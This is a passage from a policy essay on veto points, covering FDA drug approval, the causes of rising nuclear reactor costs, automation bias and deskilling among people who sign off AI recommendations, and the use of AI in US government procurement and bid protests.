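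Peltzman's study drew heavy criticism at Senate hearings in 1973. The FDA pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which his model allowed for. It also argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years, so the law had mostly removed trivial ones. Peltzman replied that the agency's judgment of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant shift. A more damaging objection is that his test for waste relies on sales, which reflect what doctors prescribe. The test works only if doctors learn from experience fairly quickly, and they may go on prescribing a poor drug for years. His safety estimates were weaker still, because nobody knew how often disasters or major advances would occur under either system.

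Wardell's evidence was harder to dismiss. In 1973 the FDA told senators that Americans were not missing any significant drug that had been proven safe and effective, but a year later the director of its Bureau of Drugs conceded that some foreign drugs offered real gains. The problem lay partly within the FDA, which approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one official had the power to block approvals, distrusted whatever drug companies said and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. This official was as independent as Frances Kelsey, whose scepticism had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but probably kept useful medicines from patients. Even so, practolol, one of the heart drugs that critics wanted approved, later damaged some British patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

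A 1992 law sped up reviews by letting the FDA collect fees from companies in return for meeting deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives these as twelve months for a standard application and six for a priority one. Mulligan cites research by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, who found that patients gained significantly with minimal loss of safety. That result depends heavily on one painkiller, Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 until 2004. Philipson's team relied on voluntary reports to the FDA and put the deaths from Vioxx at 1,349. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues used medical records to estimate that the drug had caused at least 88,000 heart attacks, 44 per cent of them fatal. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as a mathematical model. If his estimate is right, the harm from Vioxx alone could exceed all the gains that Philipson's team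 found, though nobody knows whether a slower review would have prevented that harm.

Generic drugs make a clearer case for removing a barrier. Doctors already know these medicines from the years they were sold under patent, so although a regulator still has to check the manufacturing, a long wait does little to protect patients. By 2015 the median approval took 42 months, against a legal limit of 180 days, and at least a quarter of markets had only one approved generic manufacturer. A generic was 6 per cent cheaper than the brand when it was the only one on sale, and 48 per cent cheaper when there were two. The delays benefited companies that were already selling. Mulligan reports that approvals rose from 54 a month to 73 after the FDA and Congress made competition a priority in 2017.

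### The price of a reactor

A second body of evidence comes from nuclear power. The Energy Information Administration's 1986 report *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covers American plants whose construction began between 1966 and 1977. In constant dollars, plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100. Three quarters of the increase came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment. The agency tried to estimate how much of the increase regulation had caused, but it had no direct measure of regulatory change, so it used rough substitutes such as the size of the nuclear industry.

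The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an article by an advocate of nuclear power, argues from the timing of cost increases that regulation made reactors more expensive. Costs jumped after a 1971 court ruling that subjected reactor licensing to a new environmental law. They jumped again after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the regulator imposed hundreds of new requirements, some on half-built plants. Reactors under construction when the accident happened had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because a project already running late was more likely to be unfinished in 1979. The article also acknowledges that a lack of standard designs and rising prices for labour and materials contributed.

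*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) builds its analysis from engineering details. Indirect costs, such as design work and site supervision, made up 72 per cent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The paper also models the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Direct interference from safety oversight on site accounted for about 30 per cent of that rise. Most of the rest came from redesign and from productivity that fell for other reasons. Interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. Safety's full share of the rise may be more than 30 per cent, since some of the redesign also served safety.

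Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) give a lower figure in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, which models why a typical American reactor of 1987 cost $1.31 billion more and took 26 months longer than a well-run one. They attribute 22.2 per cent of the extra cost and 13.0 per cent of the delay to the regulator. These shares depend on their assumptions, including that the regulator is responsible for all the rework caused by starting construction with an unfinished design. Both reactors entered service in the same year, so the comparison excludes any costs that the rules added equally to both.

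Regulation clearly made American reactors more expensive, but none of these studies shows exactly how much or puts a value on the accidents it may have prevented. They are also an imperfect guide to veto points, because much of the expense came from requirements that changed during construction. A firm decision before construction began might have cost far less. Local politics may matter as well. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) compared plants around the world and found that the economics of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric power were sensitive to political decentralisation.

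### What the cost estimates miss

The economist Alex Tabarrok writes in *Peltzman Revisited* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) of an "invisible graveyard" of people who would have lived if the FDA had approved a good drug sooner. Nobody can name them, so officials get little blame for delay. An FDA commissioner said in the 1970s that the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

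Successful refusals are also hard to see. Nobody can name the American children whom thalidomide would have injured. Without the evidence from countries that sold the drug, Kelsey might have been remembered as an obstructive official who kept a popular sedative off the market. The Cato Institute (2024) says it knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer today than in the thalidomide era. That is a fair challenge to defenders of the 1962 law, but major drug disasters are so rare that a real improvement could be hard to detect.

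Some harms also cannot be undone, which can make waiting worthwhile even when a product is probably safe. Waiting was the better choice for thalidomide because a regulator could still approve the drug later but could not reverse the birth defects it caused. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It can also favour approval. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argue that uncertain drug risks offer more to learn than well-established risks of the same size, and that the FDA should take advantage of this. If the harm is mild and doctors can learn about it only by using the drug, a limited release that the regulator can withdraw may be better than a long wait.

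A veto can also protect people without anyone using it. Seidman reports that drug companies made bigger promotional claims and gave doctors less information about hazards in Latin America, where controls were looser, than in the United States, where promotional material had to meet FDA standards. European governments that held up genetically modified crops got labelling rules in return. But bargaining power is fair only to the extent that it is fairly distributed. A group that can hold up a useful project may demand a payment unrelated to any harm it would suffer.

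### Telling a valuable veto point from a wasteful one

Four questions help to separate vetoes worth keeping from those whose loss would be a gain: whom the veto protects, whether the harm it prevents could be undone, whether the person refusing must give reasons, and whether anyone can appeal. The last two matter because other people can find a mistake in the stated reasons and correct it through an appeal.

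Drug approval does well on most of these. It protects patients, who cannot test a medicine for themselves, from injuries that may be permanent. The FDA has to tell a company why it is refusing a drug, and the company can ask for a hearing, go to court or return with better data. Its weakness is that patients who die waiting for a good drug also suffer permanent harm, and they have no appeal of their own. That is a reason to give people with fatal illnesses earlier access rather than to abolish approval.

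A homeowner usually has a weaker claim to stop a block of flats next door. Procedures vary, but the homeowner often cannot forbid the building and can instead prolong the process until the developer shrinks it or gives up. The delay protects existing residents but harms future tenants, who do not know that they would have lived there and so never attend the hearing. A finished building is hard to remove, but the developer can often reduce the extra traffic or loss of light, or pay compensation. The homeowner may have to cite a legal ground, which need not be the real motive. The developer can usually appeal, but that adds to the delay. The homeowner would have a much stronger claim if the building would flood the street, so the test has to examine the grounds for a refusal as well as who is making it.

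By this standard, an AI system that cleared a backlog of generic drug applications could do a great deal of good. Speed alone does not show that society has lost anything. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications a year, ten of which it ought to refuse. Its staff take a year to decide, and they refuse nine of the bad applications and twenty good ones. With AI, they decide in a month. If they still refuse nine bad applications but only five good ones, the public has gained, although total refusals have fallen from 29 to 14. If they refuse four bad applications and ten good ones, total refusals are also 14, but six bad products get through instead of one. Speed and total refusals are the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to check whether the agency still refuses the applications it should.

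## Whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation can still refuse

An agency that uses AI to speed up its decisions usually promises that a person will still make them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as the default safeguard in American policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state bills that require human review. The safeguard is older than language models. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of such algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies could even do harm by making faulty algorithms look legitimate.

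Sign-off, a person's approval of something a machine has prepared, leaves formal authority with the person. Real authority depends on the four conditions for using a veto point, and sign-off can fail to meet any of them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it didn't flag, weakens independence. A heavy caseload leaves too little time to review each case. If disagreeing with the machine takes more work or carries more risk than agreeing, the official has less standing to object. Deskilling, the loss of an ability after a machine has taken over the task, reduces knowledge.

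In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) similarly argue that oversight can become a rubber stamp. They also point out that most studies of reliance on AI record intentions or self-reported use, not what people do when a decision matters. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice come closer to testing whether they can refuse it.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

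In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, and people were most likely to skip an independent check when they had many other things to think about.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help poor households claim food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Thirty-one caseworkers worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that one caseworker's chatbot could be right 53 per cent of the time and another's every time.

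On average, caseworkers scored 49 per cent without the chatbot and 70 per cent with it. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw one were right about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those working unaided. On the easy questions in that group, accuracy fell from 75 per cent unaided to 30 per cent with a wrong suggestion. Many caseworkers who could have answered these questions correctly on their own got them wrong after seeing the chatbot's answer.

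The caseworkers could still refuse the chatbot's advice, but they refused good advice as well as bad. Even when the chatbot was always right, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right, so they must have turned down many correct suggestions. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate a tool must be to do more good than harm. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy to 85 per cent and a wrong one lowered it to 30. If a chatbot is right with probability *p*, caseworkers' expected accuracy is therefore 85*p* + 30(1 − *p*) per cent, which is higher than the unaided 75 per cent only if *p* is above about 0.82. Across all 35 questions, most of them hard, the threshold is only about 0.36. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers answered 85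 per cent of the study's questions correctly. If it were equally accurate on easy and hard questions, it would help a great deal with the hard ones but hardly at all with the easy ones. The easy-question threshold is based on only four questions. The researchers also asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and staff who consult a manual should catch more of a chatbot's mistakes.

Doctors made similar errors even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. The half who could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. The others, whose advice contained planted errors in three cases, scored 73.3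 per cent, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the other. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of both groups did so.

Half of the second group's cases contained no planted errors, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably about twice the average. The trial compared good AI advice with bad and had no group working without AI. It therefore shows that doctors often failed to reject bad advice, but not that they would have done better without AI.

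An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured how much worse people did when given a wrong suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Real products may be wrong much less often, which would reduce the harm but also give radiologists less reason to stay alert.

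Other studies of experts have found smaller effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts doing their own kind of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

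In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgment for the system's wrong one. In another 29, the system's correct estimate led them to fix their own mistake. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was correct, so it understates how often wrong advice led experts to give up a correct judgment. The experts also made their own estimate before they saw the advice, which may have made them harder to sway than an official who opens a file and finds the recommendation at the top.

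All of these experiments tested wrong advice rather than omissions, which an official has no chance to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people using older automated systems missed problems that the systems had not flagged.

### Forty files in eight hours

Green has a simpler reason for doubting human oversight, which is that reviewers can be short of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that the people who review automated bans on Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule".

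Suppose an official has eight hours to review 40 files, or 12 minutes each. An AI tool has recommended approving all 40, but four have a flaw serious enough to justify refusal. If she catches 75 per cent of flawed files, an average of one a day gets through, compared with 2.8 if she catches 30 per cent. In both cases she signs every file and has the same legal power to refuse. The rates are those of the Los Angeles caseworkers on easy questions, 75 per cent when unaided and 30 per cent when given a wrong suggestion. They are only an illustration, since reviewing a file is much more complicated than answering a multiple-choice question.

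The caseworkers spent about as long on each question with the chatbot as without it (37 seconds against 38), so haste does not explain their mistakes. A shortage of time is a separate problem. Suppose an official has eight hours to review 40 files, and a quick read takes six minutes while a full check against the original documents takes 30. She can fully check 10 files and quickly read the other 30. If her managers expect AI to save time and give her 80 files, quick reads alone fill the eight hours, and she cannot fully check any.

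Ten full checks would be more than enough to catch the four flawed files if she knew which files to choose, but a random ten would include only one of them on average. A separate warning system might direct her to the flawed files, but the tool that recommended approving them probably wouldn't.

Experimental evidence on time pressure is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave up correct judgments in about 7 per cent of assessments whether or not they were short of time, though their errors seemed to be larger under pressure. The sample was too small to do more than describe these results. The experiment also limited the time for each assessment, so it could not show what happens when a person has too many cases and decides which ones to check.

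Whether AI leaves officials more time depends partly on their managers. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, suggests that rising expectations may be absorbing productivity gains. It also found that frontline staff use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules for using it. Most public sector use comes from individuals taking up tools such as ChatGPT, not from institutions introducing them. A manager may therefore sign a report without knowing that a machine wrote part of it, as TRAX alleges happened in the White Sands award. That manager would have no particular reason to allow extra time for checking.

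### The burden of disagreeing

An official can often accept a recommendation by clicking a button, but to reject it they may have to write an explanation, persuade a manager and miss a target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. Those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

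The annotators risked only a little of their time, but officials may risk their careers. Niu illustrates the danger with a story from the court of China's Qin dynasty. Zhao Gao, the chancellor, wanted to know who would oppose him, so he brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him and some kept quiet. He later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The officials had all known it was a deer, but they learned that they could be punished for saying so. Niu thinks the penalty today is usually a damaged reputation or a name for being obstructive.

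A simple model shows how far this could distort decisions. Let *p* be the probability, in the official's own judgment, that the machine is wrong. She expects blame *F* if she follows a wrong recommendation and blame *O* if she overrules a right one, and writing up her disagreement costs her *c*. She will overrule the machine only if

*p* × *F* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *O*.

If the two kinds of blame are equal and the write-up is no burden, she overrules the machine whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it brings three times as much blame as wrongly approving its recommendation, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that it is wrong. If the write-up also adds a burden of 0.4, on a scale where *F* is 1, she needs to be more than 85 per cent sure. She would then approve many files that she believes are probably flawed.

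Blame can also make officials more willing to refuse. American drug regulators have long faced more criticism for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. For them *F* may be larger than *O*, and if it were three times as large, they would overrule a favourable recommendation if they saw a 25 per cent chance that it was wrong. So a requirement to give reasons need not weaken refusal, but it does when officials have to justify only their disagreements with the machine. None of the experiments described here varied what happens to an official's career after an override, so the size of this effect in real agencies is unknown.

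### Detection rates after the tool arrived

Independence, time and protection from blame are of little use to an official who can no longer judge the file. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection tools in late 2021 and then used them on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tools arrived and the three months after.

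*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

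The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou's main worry is that the two groups of patients differed. The later group contained more men, but that cannot explain the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas. Other differences might explain it, since it is unclear whether chance alone determined which patients in the later period had a colonoscopy without AI. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

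Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have got used to a tool that pointed out suspicious spots, and looked less carefully on days without it. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used such a tool. Such a habit might disappear soon after a hospital withdrew the tool, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The comparison ended too early to tell whether the doctors had lost skill or formed a habit.

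Doctors generally do better with the tool switched on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. But Zhou's own hospital saw no improvement in a three-month trial and stopped using its system. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become less careful through using AI elsewhere.

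If officials lose skills in this way, their agency would find it hard to notice until the tool failed or someone tried to work without it. Spotting growths on a screen is a different skill from reading a drug application or a bid, so the Polish result doesn't prove that officials have lost the ability to work unaided, but it is a reason to test them without their tools.

### Officials who ignore, select or edit

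Many people do not defer to machines. The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing* reports that Thea Snow interviewed frontline officials who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgment. The next largest group ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. Interviews are a weak test of automation bias, since people who defer may not realise it, but they are good evidence that some officials feel free to ignore a tool.

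Experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This selective use of advice shows that people can still refuse a recommendation, but their refusals may depend on prejudice rather than the quality of the advice.

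Evidence from working hospitals is also more reassuring than the experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. An analysis of their clinical notes could not distinguish them from those of doctors who had not received the assessment, so the specialists probably had not copied it. They may have exercised independent judgment or paid the chatbot little attention.

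A harder test is whether a person with AI decides better than either would alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials with doctors. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a 2025 trial, access to GPT-4 improved their decisions about patient care but slowed them down. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. The doctor and the model together did not reliably do better than the model alone in any of these three trials.

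If the person adds nothing to accuracy, it is harder to argue that human sign-off makes a good system better, and an agency has a financial reason to drop the person or reduce the review to a formality. But there are reasons besides accuracy to keep someone who can refuse. Austria's voters and the European governments that delayed genetically modified crops were partly deciding what they were willing to accept, which a diagnostic score cannot measure.

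In Colorado, officials improved on a machine's work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that drafted follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits and for their former employers. Eight adjudicators, the officials who decide the claims, prepared 788 sets of questions for 200 past claims, some with the tool and some without. They left the tool's draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time and almost never discarded it entirely. Reviewers who did not know which version was which strongly preferred the edited drafts to the tool's own.

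But the reviewers rated the edited drafts no higher than those the adjudicators wrote unaided, though the tool did help two adjudicators whose unaided questions had been weaker than their colleagues'. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which could easily have been chance. On the harder claims, the adjudicators spent as much time editing as they had saved on the first draft. An agency that wanted to use that time for more claims would have to give up some of the editing. The eight adjudicators were chosen by their agency, had no backlog to clear, and were drafting questions, not approving claims.

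## Public procurement

A government that buys technology can do more than people who sign off recommendations, because it decides what to ask for as well as responding to what it receives. A purchase has several stages, and at most of them somebody can refuse a product or insist on a different one.

An agency begins by stating a need. Refusing a technology is easiest at this stage, because an agency that decides it doesn't need drones never has to compare them. Officials then do market research to find out which products exist and who could supply them. The agency publishes its requirements and the criteria for choosing a winner, and companies bid. Evaluators check whether each bid meets the mandatory requirements and judge the merits of those that do. An official picks the winner. In US federal purchasing, a contracting officer must also find the company "responsible", meaning it has the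 money, record and integrity to do the work. Losing bidders can protest to the agency, to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or to the Court of Federal Claims. The court can order a remedy. GAO can only recommend one, but agencies nearly always comply.

The power to refuse a technology shrinks as a procurement proceeds. Whoever writes the requirements can rule out a whole class of products, but an evaluator can usually reject only a particular bid. A bid protest concerns whether the agency followed the law and its own criteria. An AI tool that drafts requirements might therefore affect the spread of a technology more than one that scores bids, though the disputes so far have been about scoring.

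### Buying as a way to change a technology

In the early 1980s almost no new American cars had airbags. The federal government had required automatic crash protection, cancelled the requirement in 1981, and lost a Supreme Court case over the cancellation in 1983. Around the time regulators were working on a replacement, the General Services Administration ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags for the government fleet, and Ford supplied them for the 1985 model year. Ford gained a guaranteed customer, and officials could see how airbags performed in ordinary driving.

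GSA's airbag order was tiny compared with the roughly 11 million new cars that Americans bought in 1985, and regulation did far more to spread airbags. A 1984 rule phased in automatic protection, which carmakers could provide with either airbags or automatic seat belts, and a 1991 law required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The order probably helped by making it harder to argue that airbags were impractical. GSA could place it without waiting for a regulation, because it only had to change its own requirements for the cars it bought.

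Some American cities and counties have used purchasing rules to restrain surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California adopted an early example in 2016, and roughly two dozen places have followed. Under a typical ordinance, the police must get the elected council's approval before they buy surveillance equipment or accept it as a gift. They must also publish a policy for its use and a report on what it does, what it costs and how it is likely to affect civil liberties. The public can comment before the council votes. Before these ordinances, a police department could often obtain such equipment with a federal grant before most council members had heard of it.

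These ordinances give the council standing and time, but they do less for its independence because the department that wants the equipment usually writes the report. Oakland sends proposals to a privacy commission first, but such bodies generally only advise. In 2023 San Diego's privacy board recommended rejecting a police plan for streetlight cameras and number plate readers, and the council approved the plan anyway. In 2024 San Francisco voters changed the default, letting police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. By then, officers may have come to depend on it.

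### Compliance checks and judgments

George Mason University distinguishes two kinds of software used to review bids. One applies fixed rules, such as a page limit, and people can trace how it reached a result. The other is generative AI, which contributes to the analysis by summarising bids or suggesting their strengths and weaknesses.

Several of the best-known federal tools belong mainly to the first kind. The Army's Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) is a software robot that gathers a company's registration and performance records from government databases. A contracting officer then decides whether the company is responsible. The IRS has automated a similar check. It also used automation to add a clause to more than 1,400 existing contracts in about three days, which might otherwise have taken staff a year. The clause implemented Congress's ban on certain Chinese telecommunications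 equipment, so in that case automation strengthened a refusal that Congress had already made.

GSA designed its Contract Acquisition Lifecycle Intelligence tool, or CALI, to check a bid's format, forms and formal declarations, and also whether the bid meets each requirement in the solicitation. Whether a form is missing is a matter of fact, but deciding whether several paragraphs satisfy a technical requirement can take judgment. Evaluators see the result with a confidence score for each requirement. GSA's early descriptions presented CALI as still in training, so they are better evidence of what the agency wanted than of how evaluators use the tool.

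Other tools clearly influence judgment. The Special Operations Command notice allowed AI to highlight possible strengths and weaknesses, which decide the award in many competitions. Timm's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* lists AI uses from civilian agencies' public inventories. One use, at the Department of Health and Human Services, is "co-drafting technical evaluation documents". The Department of Veterans Affairs reports tools for automated compliance checks and for drafting and analysing procurement documents, so AI could be involved in a purchase before any company has bid.

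Market research may be the stage where AI's influence is hardest to see. If an official asks a chatbot which companies sell a product, a supplier that the chatbot leaves out may never find out, even though the official can still legally consider it. There are no published figures on how often officials do market research this way.

Compliance checks are not always the safer use of AI. Suppose a tool checks 100 requirements and is right 99 per cent of the time on each, with independent errors. It would pass a fully compliant bid on all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100), and wrongly fail it on at least one requirement the other 63 per cent. Looking up every flagged passage takes evaluators a few minutes. If they disqualify the bid because of the flag alone, nobody weighs its merits. The agency would normally tell the company which requirement it had failed, so the company would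 at least know what to dispute.

### What the Army conceded and what TRAX alleges

The White Sands award is the most detailed public dispute about AI in bid evaluation, although nobody has established that the evaluators used AI. Southwest Range Services won the roughly $450 million contract at a price $29.4 million, or about 7 per cent, above TRAX International's. The solicitation allowed paying more for a better technical bid because it made the other factors, combined, significantly more important than price.

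GAO denied TRAX's protest on 14 May 2026, although the Army had conceded that it assigned TRAX a weakness by mistake. Under GAO's rules, a protester must also show "competitive prejudice", meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the mistake. GAO found none, because the selecting official had cited the strengths of Southwest Range's bid to explain why it was better. Without the weakness, Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one, and each would have had four ordinary strengths.

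The account so far rests on GAO's findings and the Army's concession, while TRAX's claims about AI come from its later complaint to the Court of Federal Claims. According to Washington Technology, TRAX alleges that the Army used AI that hallucinated, or presented false statements as fact, several times. TRAX calls the mistaken weakness a "classic AI hallucination" and argues that removing it might have changed the award, given the price premium. It also raises the possibility that an AI tool identified some of Southwest Range's strengths. The Army says that the selecting official used no AI, which leaves open whether the evaluation board did.

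If a tool did invent findings, the strengths would matter more than the weakness, because they decided the award. However, GAO examined three of the disputed strengths in detail and traced each to the text of Southwest Range's bid. One was a plan to keep all of the current staff. TRAX said the bid promised to keep only 97 per cent, but GAO found that this figure described the start of an earlier contract in 2019. TRAX had misread its rival's bid much as the Army had misread TRAX's, so a misreading alone is weak evidence that AI was used.

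GAO did not have to find out how the Army's mistake arose because it had decided that the weakness did not affect the result. This is a sensible way to settle one award, but it is unlikely to reveal a faulty tool. If the same software added a false weakness to bids in fifty competitions without changing the results, fifty protests could fail without anyone having to examine the software.

The lawsuit might lead to that examination. TRAX wants the court to order a new evaluation and award decision. According to the latest reports, the case is at an early stage and could still face a motion to dismiss, and none mentions a ruling on whether the Army used AI. If the case survives, TRAX could seek the evaluation board's records and ask its members how they worked.

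### An argument without records

An earlier protester, Salient CRGT, had also accused an agency of relying on AI. Salient had competed to provide cloud services for the system the federal government uses to vet its personnel. According to GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency chose Omni Fed in June 2025, and Salient protested. The agency agreed to reevaluate the two bids, then chose Omni again. Omni's price was about $472 million and Salient's about $550 million. Evaluators had high confidence in Omni's technical approach and low confidence in Salient's.

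In its second protest, Salient claimed that the agency had improperly relied on AI "rather than agency evaluators". GAO dismissed the argument as abandoned and denied the rest of the protest on 5 January 2026, so it never decided whether the agency had used AI or whether doing so would have been improper. Burr & Forman suggests that Salient lacked the information to support the claim. That is plausible, but Salient was not the firm's client and may have thought its other arguments were stronger.

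A company protesting a contract award needs records of AI use because it has to show both that the evaluation went wrong and that the error mattered. It can spot a wrongly reported weakness by checking the evaluation against its own bid, but an omission may leave no trace. If an AI summary left out a technical advantage, the company could learn why the advantage received no credit only from the summary and a record of who relied on it.

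The Special Operations Command notice described an "output-only system" whose generated report data "is not saved". A bidder in that competition might be unable to reconstruct what the evaluators saw. George Mason University recommends that agencies keep records of how they used a tool, what it produced, and what the evaluators accepted or rejected and how they reached their conclusions.

A deleted AI summary of a bid is harder to account for than an evaluator's discarded notes. GAO lets agencies discard individual evaluators' notes if the final record explains the decision adequately, and an agency could reasonably compare an AI summary to those notes. But the agency can still ask the evaluator why she gave a bid no credit for a feature, and check her answer against the bid. With a deleted summary there is no one to ask, and running the same model again may produce a different one. Keeping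 the outputs would also protect honest agencies, which could use them to show that evaluators had corrected the tool.

### Three sets of rules

No federal acquisition rule specifically governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, but existing rules still apply. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the selecting official to exercise independent judgment but allows the official to use reports prepared by others, so officials could lawfully adopt an evaluation board's findings long before AI tools existed. The regulation also reserves certain functions for government personnel, which might rule out an award that a tool effectively decided. Ira Rushing, a lawyer, predicted in an interview with Federal News Network that an agency with poor records of human review will look arbitrary in court. Timm, writing in 2026, found that no bid protest had yet produced a decision on the merits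 of the issue.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, issued a second set of rules in two 2025 memoranda. They require civilian agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum risk practices for these uses. According to Timm, they must also disclose such a use in the solicitation when the AI evaluates bids. The memoranda exempt the Defense Department.

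Timm, who represents contractors in bid protests, reviewed civilian agencies' AI inventories for 2026 and found more than 50 relevant uses in procurement or administration. Agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact. The few solicitations that warned bidders about AI all came from the Defense Department, which was not required to warn them. The Department of Veterans Affairs had not carried out an independent review of its procurement tools, did not monitor them continuously and did not train their operators.

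Timm says there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact, but the definition is more open to argument. An agency could reply that a lost contract does not affect anyone's rights or safety, or that the tool merely organises material for a person who makes the decision. The second reply is more troubling because it assumes that the tool has little influence on the decision, which is the question in dispute. If evaluators rarely depart from a tool's list of strengths, the list is a principal basis for the award, even if the agency promised human judgment in the solicitation. But agencies decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, and they have to examine how much the tool matters only if they decide that it is.

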